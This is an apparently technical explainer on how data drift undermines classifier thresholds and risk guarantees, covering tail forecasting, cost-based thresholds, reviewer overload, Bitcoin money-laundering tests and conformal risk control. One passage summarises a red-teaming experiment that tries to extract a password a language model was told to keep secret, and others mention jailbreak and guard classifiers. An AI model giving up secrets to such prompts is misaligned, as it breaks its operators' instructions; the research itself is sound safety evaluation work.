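The identity covers only drift that reweights familiar cases. A new kind of case had a share of zero in the old data, and zero divided by α is still zero, so the calculation gives it no chance of appearing. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the problem is partly one of definition. If the old data contain no cases like the new one, they don't determine how input relates to truth for such cases, so the change in that relation is not well defined.

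The limit does not apply to concept shift either, because concept shift can change the average loss on a kind of case even when that kind is no more common than before.

These exceptions may cover much of what happens in practice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, studied natural changes in five tabular datasets and found that changes in the relation between input and truth were more common than changes in the inputs. Training methods designed to withstand the worst reweighting did no better than ordinary ones. Most of the comparisons were between places rather than dates, so the balance between the two kinds of change may be different for a classifier that stays in one hospital or bank.

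Even the drop in scores in the running example breaks the condition if each score counts as its own kind of case. When the positives' mean falls from 5 to 4, positives that score 3 become about 4.5 times as common, and those that score 1 about 33 times. The ratio keeps growing as the score falls, so no α is small enough to meet the condition. At α = 10%, the limit of 28% is still above the new miss rate of 18.1%, but the identity didn't guarantee that. Methods that aim to keep CVaR below a limit face a similar difficulty, and Shi and colleagues' method assumes that losses have the same distribution during calibration and afterwards.

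### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A test set may contain none of the failures that matter most. A failure that affects one case in a million will probably not appear among 10,000 test cases, but it will appear about once a month in the running example. One response is to measure how close the system comes to failing on each test case and extrapolate.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a limited set of test requests to forecast the risk of harmful responses across many more requests. They estimate the probability *p* that a model gives a harmful response to each test request, even if it has never given one, and convert it into a danger rating, −log(−log *p*). They then take the ten requests with the highest ratings and plot the logarithm of the share of requests above each rating. If the points lie close to a straight line, they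 extend it to forecast the ratings for much larger numbers of requests. For example, if one test request in 10 has a rating above 2, one in 100 above 4 and one in 1,000 above 6, the forecast is that one in a million will have a rating above 12.

The method often worked when the test requests resembled the later ones. Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, 34% of the forecasts were too low. They assumed that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, and point out that data from a trial release can't account for changes over time.

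*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses where such forecasts go wrong. Some of the error is chance, because the line depends on only a few test cases, and some comes from the shape of the tail. If the tail is heavier than the forecaster assumed, very high ratings become rare more slowly than the line predicts and the forecast tends to be too low, whereas it tends to be too high if they become rare faster.

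A forecast can also be too low because the test set lacks a rare, dangerous kind of case. Suppose one case in 100,000 is of this kind both before and after launch. A test set of 10,000 cases has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million cases will almost certainly contain some. If drift introduces such cases only after launch, the test set has no chance of containing any. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore treat an unlucky test set and a changed population as two ends of the same scale.

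A very small drift can make the forecast badly wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum construct two populations that have very different tails but are almost identical by two common measures of the difference between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance. In the test population, ratings follow an exponential distribution, and one case in a million has a rating above 13.8. The deployment population is the same except that two cases in every million come from a much more dangerous group. This can raise the rating that one case in a million exceeds from 13.8 to at least 23.8, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most about 0.00003. In the running example, two cases in a million would be only 2% of the positives.

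A limit on the tail is more useful than a limit on the overall difference. Suppose drift makes cases rated above any high threshold at most ρ times as common as in testing. A team can then forecast the worst of ρ*N* cases instead of *N*. If it expects a million cases and believes that dangerous ones could become ten times as common, it should forecast for ten million. A limit of 1/α on the growth of every kind of case implies this condition with ρ = 1/α, and both approaches require the team to choose the limit without having seen the drift. The larger forecast is still subject to extrapolation error, so it isn't a guaranteed maximum.

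These errors can be large even without drift. Schwarzer and Niekum tested 11 language models on real user requests labelled toxic in a dataset. For each forecast, they used 44 requests to predict the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the prediction, with no clear trend by model size. An offensive first word is a mild failure, however. The direction of the error also depends on the measure, and with 5,000 test cases, the forecasts for four of five other measures, including the length and toxicity of replies, were too high on average.

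Their experiment with a deliberate change of population is closer to drift. They told a language model to keep a password secret, then tried to extract it with several families of prompts. When the test and deployment prompts came from the same mixture, forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 60. When the test prompts came only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts came from the others, forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 5,000.

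Schwarzer and Niekum reduced the error by training the model to have a more predictable tail. The improvement was about as large whether or not the population changed, but the training needed examples of the deployment prompts. They did not test an unanticipated change.

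## Why can a threshold chosen at launch become unsafe?

Operators often set a classifier's threshold once, based on the costs, scores and review staff they have at launch. The threshold can become unsafe if the same score later means a higher chance of harm, or if the classifier flags more cases than reviewers can check. Both can happen while the classifier ranks cases almost as well as before.

### The threshold that minimises cost

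Suppose a case has probability *p* of being positive, a false positive costs *c* and a miss costs *C*. Flagging the case has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, because a flag is a mistake only if the case is negative. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of *pC*. Flagging is at least as cheap when (1 − *p*)*c* ≤ *pC*, which rearranges to

*p* ≥ *c* / (*c* + *C*).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule, which other papers write as C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN). If a false negative costs ten times as much as a false positive, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. If it costs 25 times as much, the threshold is 1/26, or 3.8%.

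The costs can also differ from case to case. Elkan imagines a bank that loses the full amount when it approves a fraudulent card payment and earns 2% when it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. By the same reasoning, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above 2.1%, so a threshold that suits small payments is much too high for large ones.

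In the running example, a false positive costs $10 and an average miss costs $10,990, so the best threshold is a probability of 0.091%. At launch, a case with that probability scores 2.94. The operators' threshold of 3.09 is slightly too high and costs them about $41,000 a month, compared with $38,000 at 2.94.

The formula contains only the costs, so while they stay the same, the threshold should stay at the same probability, however common positives become. But this works only if the classifier's probabilities are right (Roitman, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*). If the true chance that a case with a given score is positive changes, a threshold fixed at that score no longer matches the costs. When the positives' mean score falls from 5 to 4 in the running example, the chance that a case scoring 3.09 is positive rises from 0.2% to 0.8%. The best threshold is still a probability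 of 0.091%, but the score that corresponds to it falls from 2.94 to 2.55.

Calibration matters most near the threshold. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, note that a model can be badly calibrated elsewhere and still lead to the best decisions, as long as the true risk is high enough to justify acting for cases above the threshold and too low for cases below it. For example, if the threshold is 9.1%, reporting a 60% risk for patients whose true risk is 90% doesn't change the decision, because both figures are above the threshold.

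A team can also choose a threshold without trusting the classifier's probabilities, by trying many thresholds on labelled cases and keeping the one with the lowest total loss. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) explains that this requires only that the classifier rank cases well. Elkan recommends this approach for naive Bayes, a simple method whose probabilities tend to be too extreme. However, the chosen threshold is right only for data like the labelled cases, so drift can make it outdated too.

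### When positives become more common

A change in the base rate alone (label shift) alters what a score means, and Elkan also derives a correction for this. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a case is positive divided by the chance that it is negative:

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)],

where π is the old base rate and π′ is the new one. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) derives a version for any number of classes.

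Suppose a miss does ten times as much harm as a false positive, so the classifier is set at launch to flag cases it scores at 9.1% or higher. If the base rate then rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the odds that any given case is positive rise about tenfold. For a case scored at 9.1%, the odds rise from 1:10 to about 1:1, so its chance of being positive is now about 50%. A case scored at 5% now has about a 35% chance, but the classifier still doesn't flag it. The threshold should fall to about 1%, which is the score the classifier now gives a case with a true chance of 9.1%.

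The table applies this to the running example's scores, using the lower cost ratio of ten. Losses are in units of one false positive.

| | Score threshold | Misses a month | False positives a month | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old base rate | 3.88 | 13 | 52 | 184 |
| New base rate, same threshold | 3.88 | 132 | 52 | 1,370 |
| New base rate, best threshold | 3.42 | 57 | 312 | 880 |

The AUROC and the 13% miss rate at the old threshold are the same before and after the change. But there are now ten times as many positives, so the classifier misses ten times as many. The team could avoid more than half of these misses by accepting 260 more false positives. If it keeps the old threshold, its losses are about 55% higher than necessary.

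A fall in the base rate has the opposite effect. If positives become ten times rarer, a case the classifier scores at 9.1% has about a 1% chance of being positive, and the threshold on the old scale should rise to about 50%. Keeping the old threshold wastes money on false positives but doesn't increase the number of misses.

Flores and colleagues point out that a team needs good calibration over a range of scores if it doesn't know what the base rate will be. In this example, the model would have to be well calibrated everywhere between 1% and 9.1% on the old scale.

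The correction is safe only if the base rate is all that has changed, which can be hard to tell before the true labels arrive. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) proves that two changes can produce the same average score but require opposite responses. Suppose positives and negatives are equally common, with mean scores of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Both kinds of error are equally harmful, so the best threshold is 0. The average score of all cases then rises from 0 to 0.5.

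If every score has risen by 0.5, raising the threshold to 0.5 reduces the share of wrong decisions from 18.8% to 15.9%. If the average score rose instead because positives now make up 75% of cases, the threshold should fall to −0.55, and raising it to 0.5 would increase the share of wrong decisions from 15.9% to 24.8%. A team that adjusts its threshold to follow the average score may therefore make a dangerous threshold worse. The same uncertainty about why scores rose affects jailbreak detectors, which look for attempts to trick a language model into breaking its rules.

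### When there are more flags than reviewers

Real teams can review only a limited number of flags, but the cost formula treats each case separately, as though someone could always review one more. Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, note that investigators of Bitcoin crime have far more suspicious transactions and addresses than they can examine by hand.

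Suppose the negatives' scores in the running example rise by 0.5, perhaps because honest customers have started making larger payments. The positives' scores and the threshold of 3.09 stay the same. The classifier still flags 97 of the 100 positives, and its AUROC falls only from 0.9998 to 0.9993. But false positives rise from about 1,000 a month to 4,800. If reviewers can check 1,000 flags a month and an unreviewed flag leads to no action, most of the positives may now go unreviewed.

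| | At launch | After negatives' scores rise |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a month | 1,100 | 4,900 |
| Positives unseen if reviewers pick flags at random | 11 | 80 |
| Positives unseen if reviewers start with the highest scores | 3 | 8 |

With random review, each flag has only about a one in five chance of reaching a reviewer. Reviewers never see about 77 of the flagged positives, and the classifier fails to flag three more. Measuring the classifier alone would still give a miss rate of 2.8%, although the whole system misses 80% of positives.

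Reviewing the highest scores first prevents most of this harm, because most positives still score above most of the flagged negatives. In effect, it raises the threshold from 3.09 to 3.62, leaving only 1,000 cases. Eight positives still go unseen, which raises the chance of a severe harm within a year to 63%, from 29% at launch, when every flag was reviewed. This approach also depends on good ranking. If the positives' mean score falls to 4 at the same time, about 35 positives go unseen.

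An overload also changes the cost of a false positive. In the running example, this cost is $10 of a reviewer's time, but overloaded reviewers have no spare time. With random review, one more false positive in the queue slightly reduces every positive's chance of being read, which costs about $45 in extra misses. With highest-score-first review, a false positive that scores below 3.62 costs nothing because nobody will reach it. So the best threshold depends on the queue's size and the order of review as well as the two costs.

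The software upgrade to the Scottish mammography machines could have caused this kind of overload, since it roughly tripled the share of women the classifier recalled.

### A test on Bitcoin transactions

In *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, Bhatt and Sharma (2026) measured the losses caused by outdated thresholds in money-laundering detection. They used 46,564 Bitcoin transactions that Elliptic, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, had labelled as licit or illicit. Of these, 9.8% were illicit. The data cover 49 time steps, about two weeks apart, which run from about January 2016 to October 2017 according to *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026).

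For each step, Bhatt and Sharma trained a logistic regression on the previous ten steps, or fewer at the start. They chose the threshold with the lowest loss on the training data and applied it to the new step. They then compared the result with that of the best threshold in hindsight, which they found using the new step's labels. No real team could use the hindsight threshold, because those labels arrive too late.

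The table gives average losses over 48 steps, again in units of one false positive.

| Cost of a miss | Loss with the past threshold | Loss with the hindsight threshold | Ratio of the average losses | Average of each step's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 202 | 134 | 1.51 | 1.97 |
| 25 | 360 | 205 | 1.75 | 2.23 |

The last column is higher because steps with small losses count as much as steps with large ones. A step with losses of 4 and 1 has a ratio of 4, even though the past threshold's loss was only 3 units larger. The gap between the two losses also varied over time, and a few short periods accounted for much of the extra loss.

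Bhatt and Sharma refitted both the model and the threshold at every step, so these figures don't measure the harm from leaving a launch threshold unchanged. In a second test, which comes closer to that situation, they trained a model on steps 1 to 34 and used it with a fixed threshold on steps 35 to 49. For comparison, they also split all the transactions at random, as developers of medical models often do. They repeated both tests with XGBoost, a more powerful method that combines many decision trees.

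| Model and test | AUROC | PR-AUC | Total loss if a miss costs 10 | Total loss if a miss costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, random split | 0.966 | 0.769 | 2,682 | 4,082 |
| Logistic regression, later steps | 0.892 | 0.362 | 5,359 | 7,579 |
| XGBoost, random split | 0.996 | 0.978 | 834 | 1,410 |
| XGBoost, later steps | 0.935 | 0.789 | 3,488 | 7,521 |

The random split clearly made both models look safer than they were on later data, although the total losses are only roughly comparable because the two test sets differ in size and in their share of illicit transactions. Bhatt and Sharma blame the threshold more than any loss of predictive ability, but the AUROC was also lower on the later steps, so weaker ranking probably contributed.

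They conclude that a better model doesn't solve the problem. This fits the results when a miss counts as a loss of 25, where XGBoost's loss on later data was less than 1% below that of logistic regression. But when a miss counts as a loss of 10, XGBoost's loss was 35% lower. XGBoost also had lower average losses in the step-by-step test, at 114 and 274, but its average loss ratios were much higher, at 3.67 and 7.58, because its hindsight losses were lower by an even larger proportion. A team that chose between the two models by loss ratio would therefore pick logistic regression, even though its average losses were higher.

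XGBoost's rankings would also have helped a team with too few reviewers. On the later steps, every transaction in its highest-scoring 1% was illicit, compared with 43% for logistic regression.

### How much of the gap comes from drift?

Some of the gap would exist even if the data never changed, because the hindsight threshold benefits from chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives one illicit transaction a probability of 8% and four licit ones probabilities between 8% and 9.1%. Each miss adds 10 to the loss, each false positive adds 1, and there are no other errors. The correct threshold of 9.1% misses the illicit transaction, for a loss of 10. The hindsight threshold of 8% catches it but produces four false positives, for a loss of 4, so the ratio of the two losses is 2.5 without any drift.

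Choosing a threshold on the model's training data can also widen the gap. A flexible model separates its training cases almost perfectly, so a high threshold may look ideal on those cases but miss many new ones. In the test on later steps, XGBoost's threshold was 0.379 when a miss cost 25, about ten times the cost formula's value of 0.038. Even the logistic regression's average thresholds in the step-by-step test, 0.198 and 0.085, were about twice the formula's values, so its probabilities seem to have been too high near the threshold, even on its training data.

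Bhatt and Sharma also tried resetting the threshold on only the most recent two, three, five or seven steps, with the model fixed.

| Data for the threshold | Average loss if a miss costs 10 | Average loss if a miss costs 25 |
|---|---|---|
| All the training steps | 202 | 360 |
| Last 2 steps | 222 | 443 |
| Last 3 steps | 198 | 372 |
| Last 5 steps | 197 | 382 |
| Last 7 steps | 202 | 369 |
| Hindsight | 134 | 205 |

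The best reset removed about 7% of the average gap. When a miss was assigned a loss of 25, every reset increased the average loss, the two-step reset by 23%. Newer data are more relevant, but a shorter period contains fewer illicit transactions, so chance has more influence on the threshold. The recent steps also appear to be part of the model's training data. If so, the resets would share any error caused by choosing a threshold on the model's training cases.

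Resetting the threshold works better when the base rate has changed a lot. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested a classifier that predicts whether a video model has processed enough of a video to answer a question. Its original threshold came from data in which half the cases were positive. In seven test settings, only 13% to 29% were positive, and the original threshold was on average 23 percentage points less accurate than the best one. Choosing a new threshold from eight labelled videos closed 93% of that gap. The same procedure reduced accuracy in five other settings, where the base rate was still 50% and the gap was under one point.

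That success is limited because, in the settings with fewer positives, even the best possible threshold was at most 2.8 points more accurate than always answering "not ready". Accuracy also counts both kinds of error equally, so this experiment can't show how well eight labels would work where misses are much worse than false alarms.

### Does rarer crime explain the lower thresholds?

Bhatt and Sharma report that when illicit transactions were rarer, the loss-minimising threshold was lower and the loss ratio was higher. The lower threshold conflicts with the cost formula, under which the threshold shouldn't depend on the base rate if the probabilities are calibrated, and should rise if they still reflect an older, higher base rate. Bhatt and Sharma reason that false positives matter more when crime is rare, but that is also an argument for a higher threshold.

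Their appendix doesn't support the pattern either. It divides the 48 steps into thirds by their share of illicit transactions.

| Average illicit share | Threshold if a miss costs 10 | Loss ratio | Threshold if a miss costs 25 | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 0.192 | 1.64 | 0.108 | 1.88 |
| 10.0% | 0.203 | 2.13 | 0.083 | 2.38 |
| 22.5% | 0.206 | 2.12 | 0.090 | 2.43 |

The loss ratio was lowest when illicit transactions were rarest. The thresholds hardly differed when a miss cost 10. When it cost 25, the threshold was highest in the steps where illicit transactions were rarest. The data also contain an unexplained inconsistency, since the three illicit shares average 11.6% but another table in the appendix gives 8.8% for the same 48 steps.

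The best threshold can still fall if drift has compressed the scores, so that riskier cases stand out less than before. Suppose illicit transactions become half as common and a miss causes 10 times the loss of a false alarm. Correcting for the base rate alone would raise the threshold on the old scale from 9.1% to about 17%. Now suppose drift also halves each score's distance from 1%, measured in log-odds. A case that would have scored 17% then scores 4.3%, so the best threshold falls well below the original 9.1% even though crime is rarer.

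The study offers some support for this. Loss ratios tended to be higher in steps where the scores were less spread out, but differences in spread, illicit share and recent change in that share together explained only 9% to 14% of the variation in loss ratios. Bhatt and Sharma measured the spread of the middle half of the scores, which mostly reflects licit transactions and reveals little about where illicit ones score. A direct test would compare the observed share of illicit transactions at each score in different periods, but the study doesn't report this comparison.

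They add that compression was impossible to foresee, because the spread of scores in the training data didn't predict the loss ratio. A team could still notice it quickly, since new transactions have scores before anyone knows which are illicit.

Other work on the same data suggests that the illicit transactions themselves changed. In *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, Maganti (2026) finds that their share, which was 11.6% in training, fell from 11.1% at step 42 to 0.3% at step 46, after a dark market (an online market for illegal goods) closed. If only the base rate had changed, a threshold of 9.1% should have risen to about 81% by step 46. A typical step would then contain about three labelled illicit transactions, far too few to choose a new threshold from.

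Maganti attributes the change mainly to a shift in the base rate, but also reports that the models caught a smaller share of illicit transactions while precision held up. A fall in the base rate alone would lower precision and leave the share caught unchanged. *Who Sent It or How It Moved?* (2026) cites earlier research that links the decline to a change in the mix of illicit activity. If the models had rarely seen the kinds of crime that remained, they could have given them low scores, which would lower the best threshold even as crime became rarer.

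All of these results come from one dataset, which has weaknesses. Elliptic left 77% of the transactions unlabelled, and Bhatt and Sharma excluded them, so the base rate among all transactions is unknown. An audit cited by Liang and colleagues also found that many of the model's inputs summarise the activity of Bitcoin addresses over a period that includes the test steps, although Bhatt and Sharma state that the inputs use only information available at the time. When Liang and colleagues rebuilt the inputs of a related dataset without later information and tested a random forest in time order, its F1 score fell from 0.846 to 0.291. A detector in live use would probably perform worse than Bhatt and Sharma's did, though its loss ratio could be higher or lower.

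## Can a limit on tail losses be guaranteed while the data change?

If new cases resemble old ones, a team can guarantee a limit on a classifier's average loss, VaR or CVaR without knowing the shape of the loss distribution. Drift breaks that condition, and the remaining guarantees either depend on the size of the drift, which the team rarely knows, or cover only the average over a long period. Both kinds are often too weak to help when the target is as low as a 0.1% miss rate.

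### How conformal risk control works

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the average loss below a limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). It has four steps:

1. The team collects *n* labelled cases that the developers didn't use for training.
2. It chooses a loss that never rises when the threshold falls and never exceeds some maximum *B*. The simplest example is 1 for a missed positive and 0 for a caught one.
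3. It sets *r*, the highest average loss it will accept.
4. It finds the highest threshold *t* for which [*L*₁(*t*) + … + *L*ₙ(*t*) + *B*] / (*n* + 1) ≤ *r*, where *L*ᵢ(*t*) is the loss on case *i* at that threshold.

The added *B* corrects for the finite sample by treating the next case as though it will cause the largest possible loss. With this correction, the expected loss on the next case is at most *r*, however good or bad the model is, provided that the old and new cases are exchangeable.

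Cases are exchangeable if every order of them is equally probable. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) notes that independent draws from one fixed distribution are always exchangeable. Drifting data are not exchangeable, because recent cases tend to differ from older ones. Exchangeability can also fail when a classifier's decisions change which cases arrive later.

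The correction sets a minimum sample size. For a miss rate of at most 1%, the number of misses plus one, divided by *n* + 1, must be at most 1%. This requires at least 99 labelled positives, even if the classifier catches all of them. With exactly 99, the team puts the threshold just below the lowest score among them. The next positive is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so there is a 1% chance that it scores lowest and the classifier misses it. For a miss rate of at most 0.1%, the minimum is 999 labelled positives. In the running example, the team would have to label every positive for ten months to collect that many.

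This guarantee holds on average over all the samples the team might have drawn. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that any single sample can give a threshold whose true risk is above the target. With 99 positives, this happens 37% of the time. A team that wants 95% confidence that its own threshold meets the target needs about three times as many positives.

| Target miss rate | Positives needed for the average guarantee | Positives needed for 95% confidence | False positives a month at the target |
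|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 (1 month) | 299 (3 months) | 3,700 |
| 0.1% | 999 (10 months) | 2,995 (30 months) | 28,000 |

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with a limit of 10% on the average share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, that share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits exceeded the limit even though the overall average met it.

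The labelled positives must include those the classifier missed. If the team learns the true labels of flagged cases only, every positive in its sample scores above 3.09. The method would then return a threshold of about 3.09 and appear to guarantee a miss rate of 0.1%, while the true rate was 2.8%.

Rare, severe losses make the correction much larger. In the running example, misses cost an average of $308 per positive at launch, and the worst miss costs $1 million. To guarantee that this average won't rise, the team needs *B*/(*n* + 1) to be at most $308, which requires more than 3,200 labelled positives, or 32 months' worth. Even that many positives are enough only if none of them causes any loss at the chosen threshold.

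This method can't use the total cost of misses and false positives as its loss, because lowering the threshold can raise that cost. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee for such losses. With 100 candidate thresholds and 10,000 labelled cases, the expected loss can exceed the target by up to 1.8% of the largest possible loss. In the running example, that is about $18,000 per case, compared with an actual average loss of about four cents.

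### Enough data or recent data

A sample that takes ten months to collect is partly out of date when the team uses it. Suppose the positives' mean score falls by 0.1 a month, from 5 in the first month to 4 in the eleventh. If the team sets its threshold on the first ten months, aiming for a miss rate of 0.1%, it misses about 0.4% of positives in the eleventh. If it uses only the tenth month, it has 100 positives, which is too few to aim for a miss rate below about 1%, and it misses about 1.3%.

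The larger sample gives the lower miss rate here, but that rate is four times its target. The smaller sample comes closer to its own target, which is too high for a team worried about rare harms. Waiting for more data doesn't solve the problem, because the oldest cases become less relevant in the meantime.

### Limits on VaR and CVaR

Quantile risk control, developed by Snell and colleagues, limits tail losses directly. It sorts the losses on labelled cases from smallest to largest and, for each one, calculates a minimum for the share of future losses that will be no larger. All of these minimums hold at once with a chosen confidence, such as 90%. They give an upper limit on VaR at every tail fraction, and averaging those limits over the worst fraction gives an upper limit on CVaR.

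The sample contains no information about losses larger than its largest, so the method has to assume that any such loss is the maximum possible. This is a serious problem for monthly losses, which provide only one observation a month. After *n* months, the chance that more than 5% of future months will be worse than the worst so far can be as high as 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 10% at 45 months. A limit on the 95% VaR at 90% confidence therefore requires at least 45 months without drift, and a limit on the 99% VaR requires at least 230 months, or about 19 years.

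Earlier quantile methods were also much stricter than necessary. Occupancy-based quantile risk control (Shi and colleagues, 2026) is less strict. The *n* old losses, sorted by size, divide the range of possible losses into *n* + 1 intervals. If old and new losses are independent and come from the same distribution, every allocation of a given number of new losses among those intervals is equally likely. The method draws many allocations at random, treats each new loss as the largest value in its interval, calculates the VaR or CVaR for each allocation, and sets a limit that 90% of the results satisfy.

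Shi and colleagues tested this with 200 labelled cases and 500 new ones. In one task, a model listed the objects in a photograph, and the loss was the share of true objects it left out. They set a CVaR limit of 0.4 for the worst 20% of photographs. The best earlier method with a valid guarantee was so cautious that the actual CVaR averaged about 0.075, which was 0.325 below the limit, and the model listed 6.8 objects per photograph. The new method reduced the average gap to 0.082 and the number of objects listed to 3.3. The limit held in 96% of trials.

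The headline result, a 79% smaller gap, was for a measure that averages VaR between the 85th and 95th percentiles and so ignores the worst 5% of losses. With these gains, a team can meet the same limit with fewer false positives, but the tests used much larger tail fractions than the 1% or 0.1% that matter for severe harms.

### How much drift weakens the guarantee

Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a limit for arbitrary drift. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any one event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If *Z*ᵢ is the *i*th labelled case and *Z*ₙ₊₁ is the new one, then

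expected loss ≤ *r* + *B* Σ TV(*Z*ᵢ, *Z*ₙ₊₁),

where the sum runs over all *n* labelled cases. Because it is a sum rather than an average, it grows quickly. With 999 positives, each at a distance of only 0.01 from the new one, the limit on the miss rate is nearly 1,000%, which is no limit at all. To add no more than 0.1 percentage points, the average distance would have to be about one in a million.

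Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, found a tighter form, which Farinhas and colleagues extended to other losses. For losses between 0 and *B*, it is

expected loss ≤ *r* + *B* Σ *w*ᵢ TV(*Z*, *Z*ⁱ) / (1 + Σ *w*ᵢ).

Here *Z* is the whole sequence of cases, *Z*ⁱ is the same sequence with case *i* and the new case swapped, and *w*ᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the team sets for case *i* in advance. If the cases are independent and two of them are a distance *d* apart, swapping them changes the sequence by at most 2*d* − *d*². With equal weights and a distance of 0.01, the limit is about 2.1%, still 21 times the target of 0.1%.

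A small shift can do this kind of damage. Suppose one positive in 100 is now of a new kind that always scores below the threshold, and the rest are unchanged. The total variation distance is only 0.01, but the miss rate rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. In the running example, the increase amounts to one extra miss a month.

For other shifts, the limit is far too pessimistic. When the positives' mean score falls from 5 to 4, the distance is 0.38 and the tighter formula allows a miss rate of 62%. With the threshold set for a 0.1% miss rate, the true rate would rise to 1.8%. The formula weights changes among high-scoring positives, which the classifier still catches, the same as changes near the threshold. Barber and colleagues prove a stronger version that compares only the model's errors on the cases, so changes in inputs that the model ignores don't count.

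### Giving old cases different weights

One response to drift is to give older cases less weight. Barber and colleagues tried this on data about electricity use in Australia, with a model whose predicted ranges were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. When all cases had equal weight, the ranges contained it far less often than that for a long stretch, but with more weight on recent data the rate stayed close to 90%.

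However, giving older cases less weight reduces the effective sample size. In one experiment, Farinhas and colleagues gave each case 0.99 times the weight of the next newer one. These weights never add up to more than 99, however many cases there are, so the method can't guarantee a miss rate below 1%. Guaranteeing 0.1% would require a factor above 0.999. In the running example, a positive would then take about seven months to lose half its weight, so the threshold would respond slowly to drift.

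If the team knows what has changed, it can instead weight each old case by how much more common that kind of case has become. This is importance weighting, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that it restores the original guarantee under covariate shift when the weights are exactly right. For a new case *x*, the condition on the threshold becomes

[Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ)*L*ᵢ(*t*) + *w*(*x*)*B*] / [Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) + *w*(*x*)] ≤ *r*.

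If unusual cases grow from 10% to 30% of positives, each unusual case in the old sample gets a weight of 3 and each familiar case gets 0.78. The correction for a new unusual case also triples, so guaranteeing a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 labelled positives instead of 999. With fewer, the method has to flag every unusual case. Weighting can't correct for a kind of case that never appeared in the old sample.

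In practice, the team has to estimate the weights. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, allow for errors in these estimates when they calculate limits on VaR, CVaR and similar measures. They tested their method on the toxicity of a chatbot's replies, using 40,000 scored replies to ordinary requests and about 39,000 unscored requests from people deliberately trying to provoke harmful replies. Ignoring the shift gave a limit of 0.00078 on the median toxicity, slightly below the measured value of 0.00083. The corrected limit held, but at 0.01541 it was about 19 times the measured value. A limit on the tail would probably be looser still, because there are fewer data there. Reweighting has failed in other tests, on the classifiers that guard language models.

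### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Online methods don't need an estimate of the drift, because they adjust the threshold as the true labels arrive. In adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), the team keeps a working target *a* for the miss rate and uses it to set the threshold from past cases. After each positive, it updates the target:

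new *a* = old *a* + γ(*r* − *e*),

where *e* is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the working target, which lowers the threshold, and a catch raises both slightly. If *a* falls below zero, the classifier flags everything.

Gibbs and Candès prove that the average miss rate over *T* positives differs from *r* by at most (max(*a*₁, 1 − *a*₁) + γ) / (*T*γ), where *a*₁ is the first working target. This holds for any sequence of data, even one an attacker chooses, because *a* always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, so the upward and downward steps must nearly cancel out. The same argument gives a tighter limit on excess misses, with at most (*a*₁ + γ)/γ more than *rT*.

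A limit on the long-run average miss rate still permits bursts of misses, because months without misses allow more misses later. With a target of 1% and a step size of 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, the working target rises from 1% to 6.5% after eleven months and 1,100 positives without a miss. The classifier could then miss 14 positives in a row before the working target fell below zero. If it caught the rest of that month's 100 positives, its miss rate would be 14% for the month but 1.2% for the year.

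Changing the step size doesn't remove the problem. With a target of 0.1% and the same step size, one miss at the start would push the working target below zero. The classifier would then flag every case, a million a month, for the eight months it took to catch about 800 more positives. With a step size 100 times smaller, the classifier could miss 21 positives in a row before it began to flag everything.

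The long-run average also can't be used to tell a good method from a bad one. If 100 cases a month should be flagged, a classifier that flagged everything for 99 months and nothing in the hundredth would have a long-run miss rate of 1%, with all 100 misses in the same month. In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) prove that the long-run limit holds whatever weights a team gives to past cases. They tested several online methods on changing streams of language-model prompts, and every one met its long-run target. Their own method, which gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one, did about as well as using only recent data.

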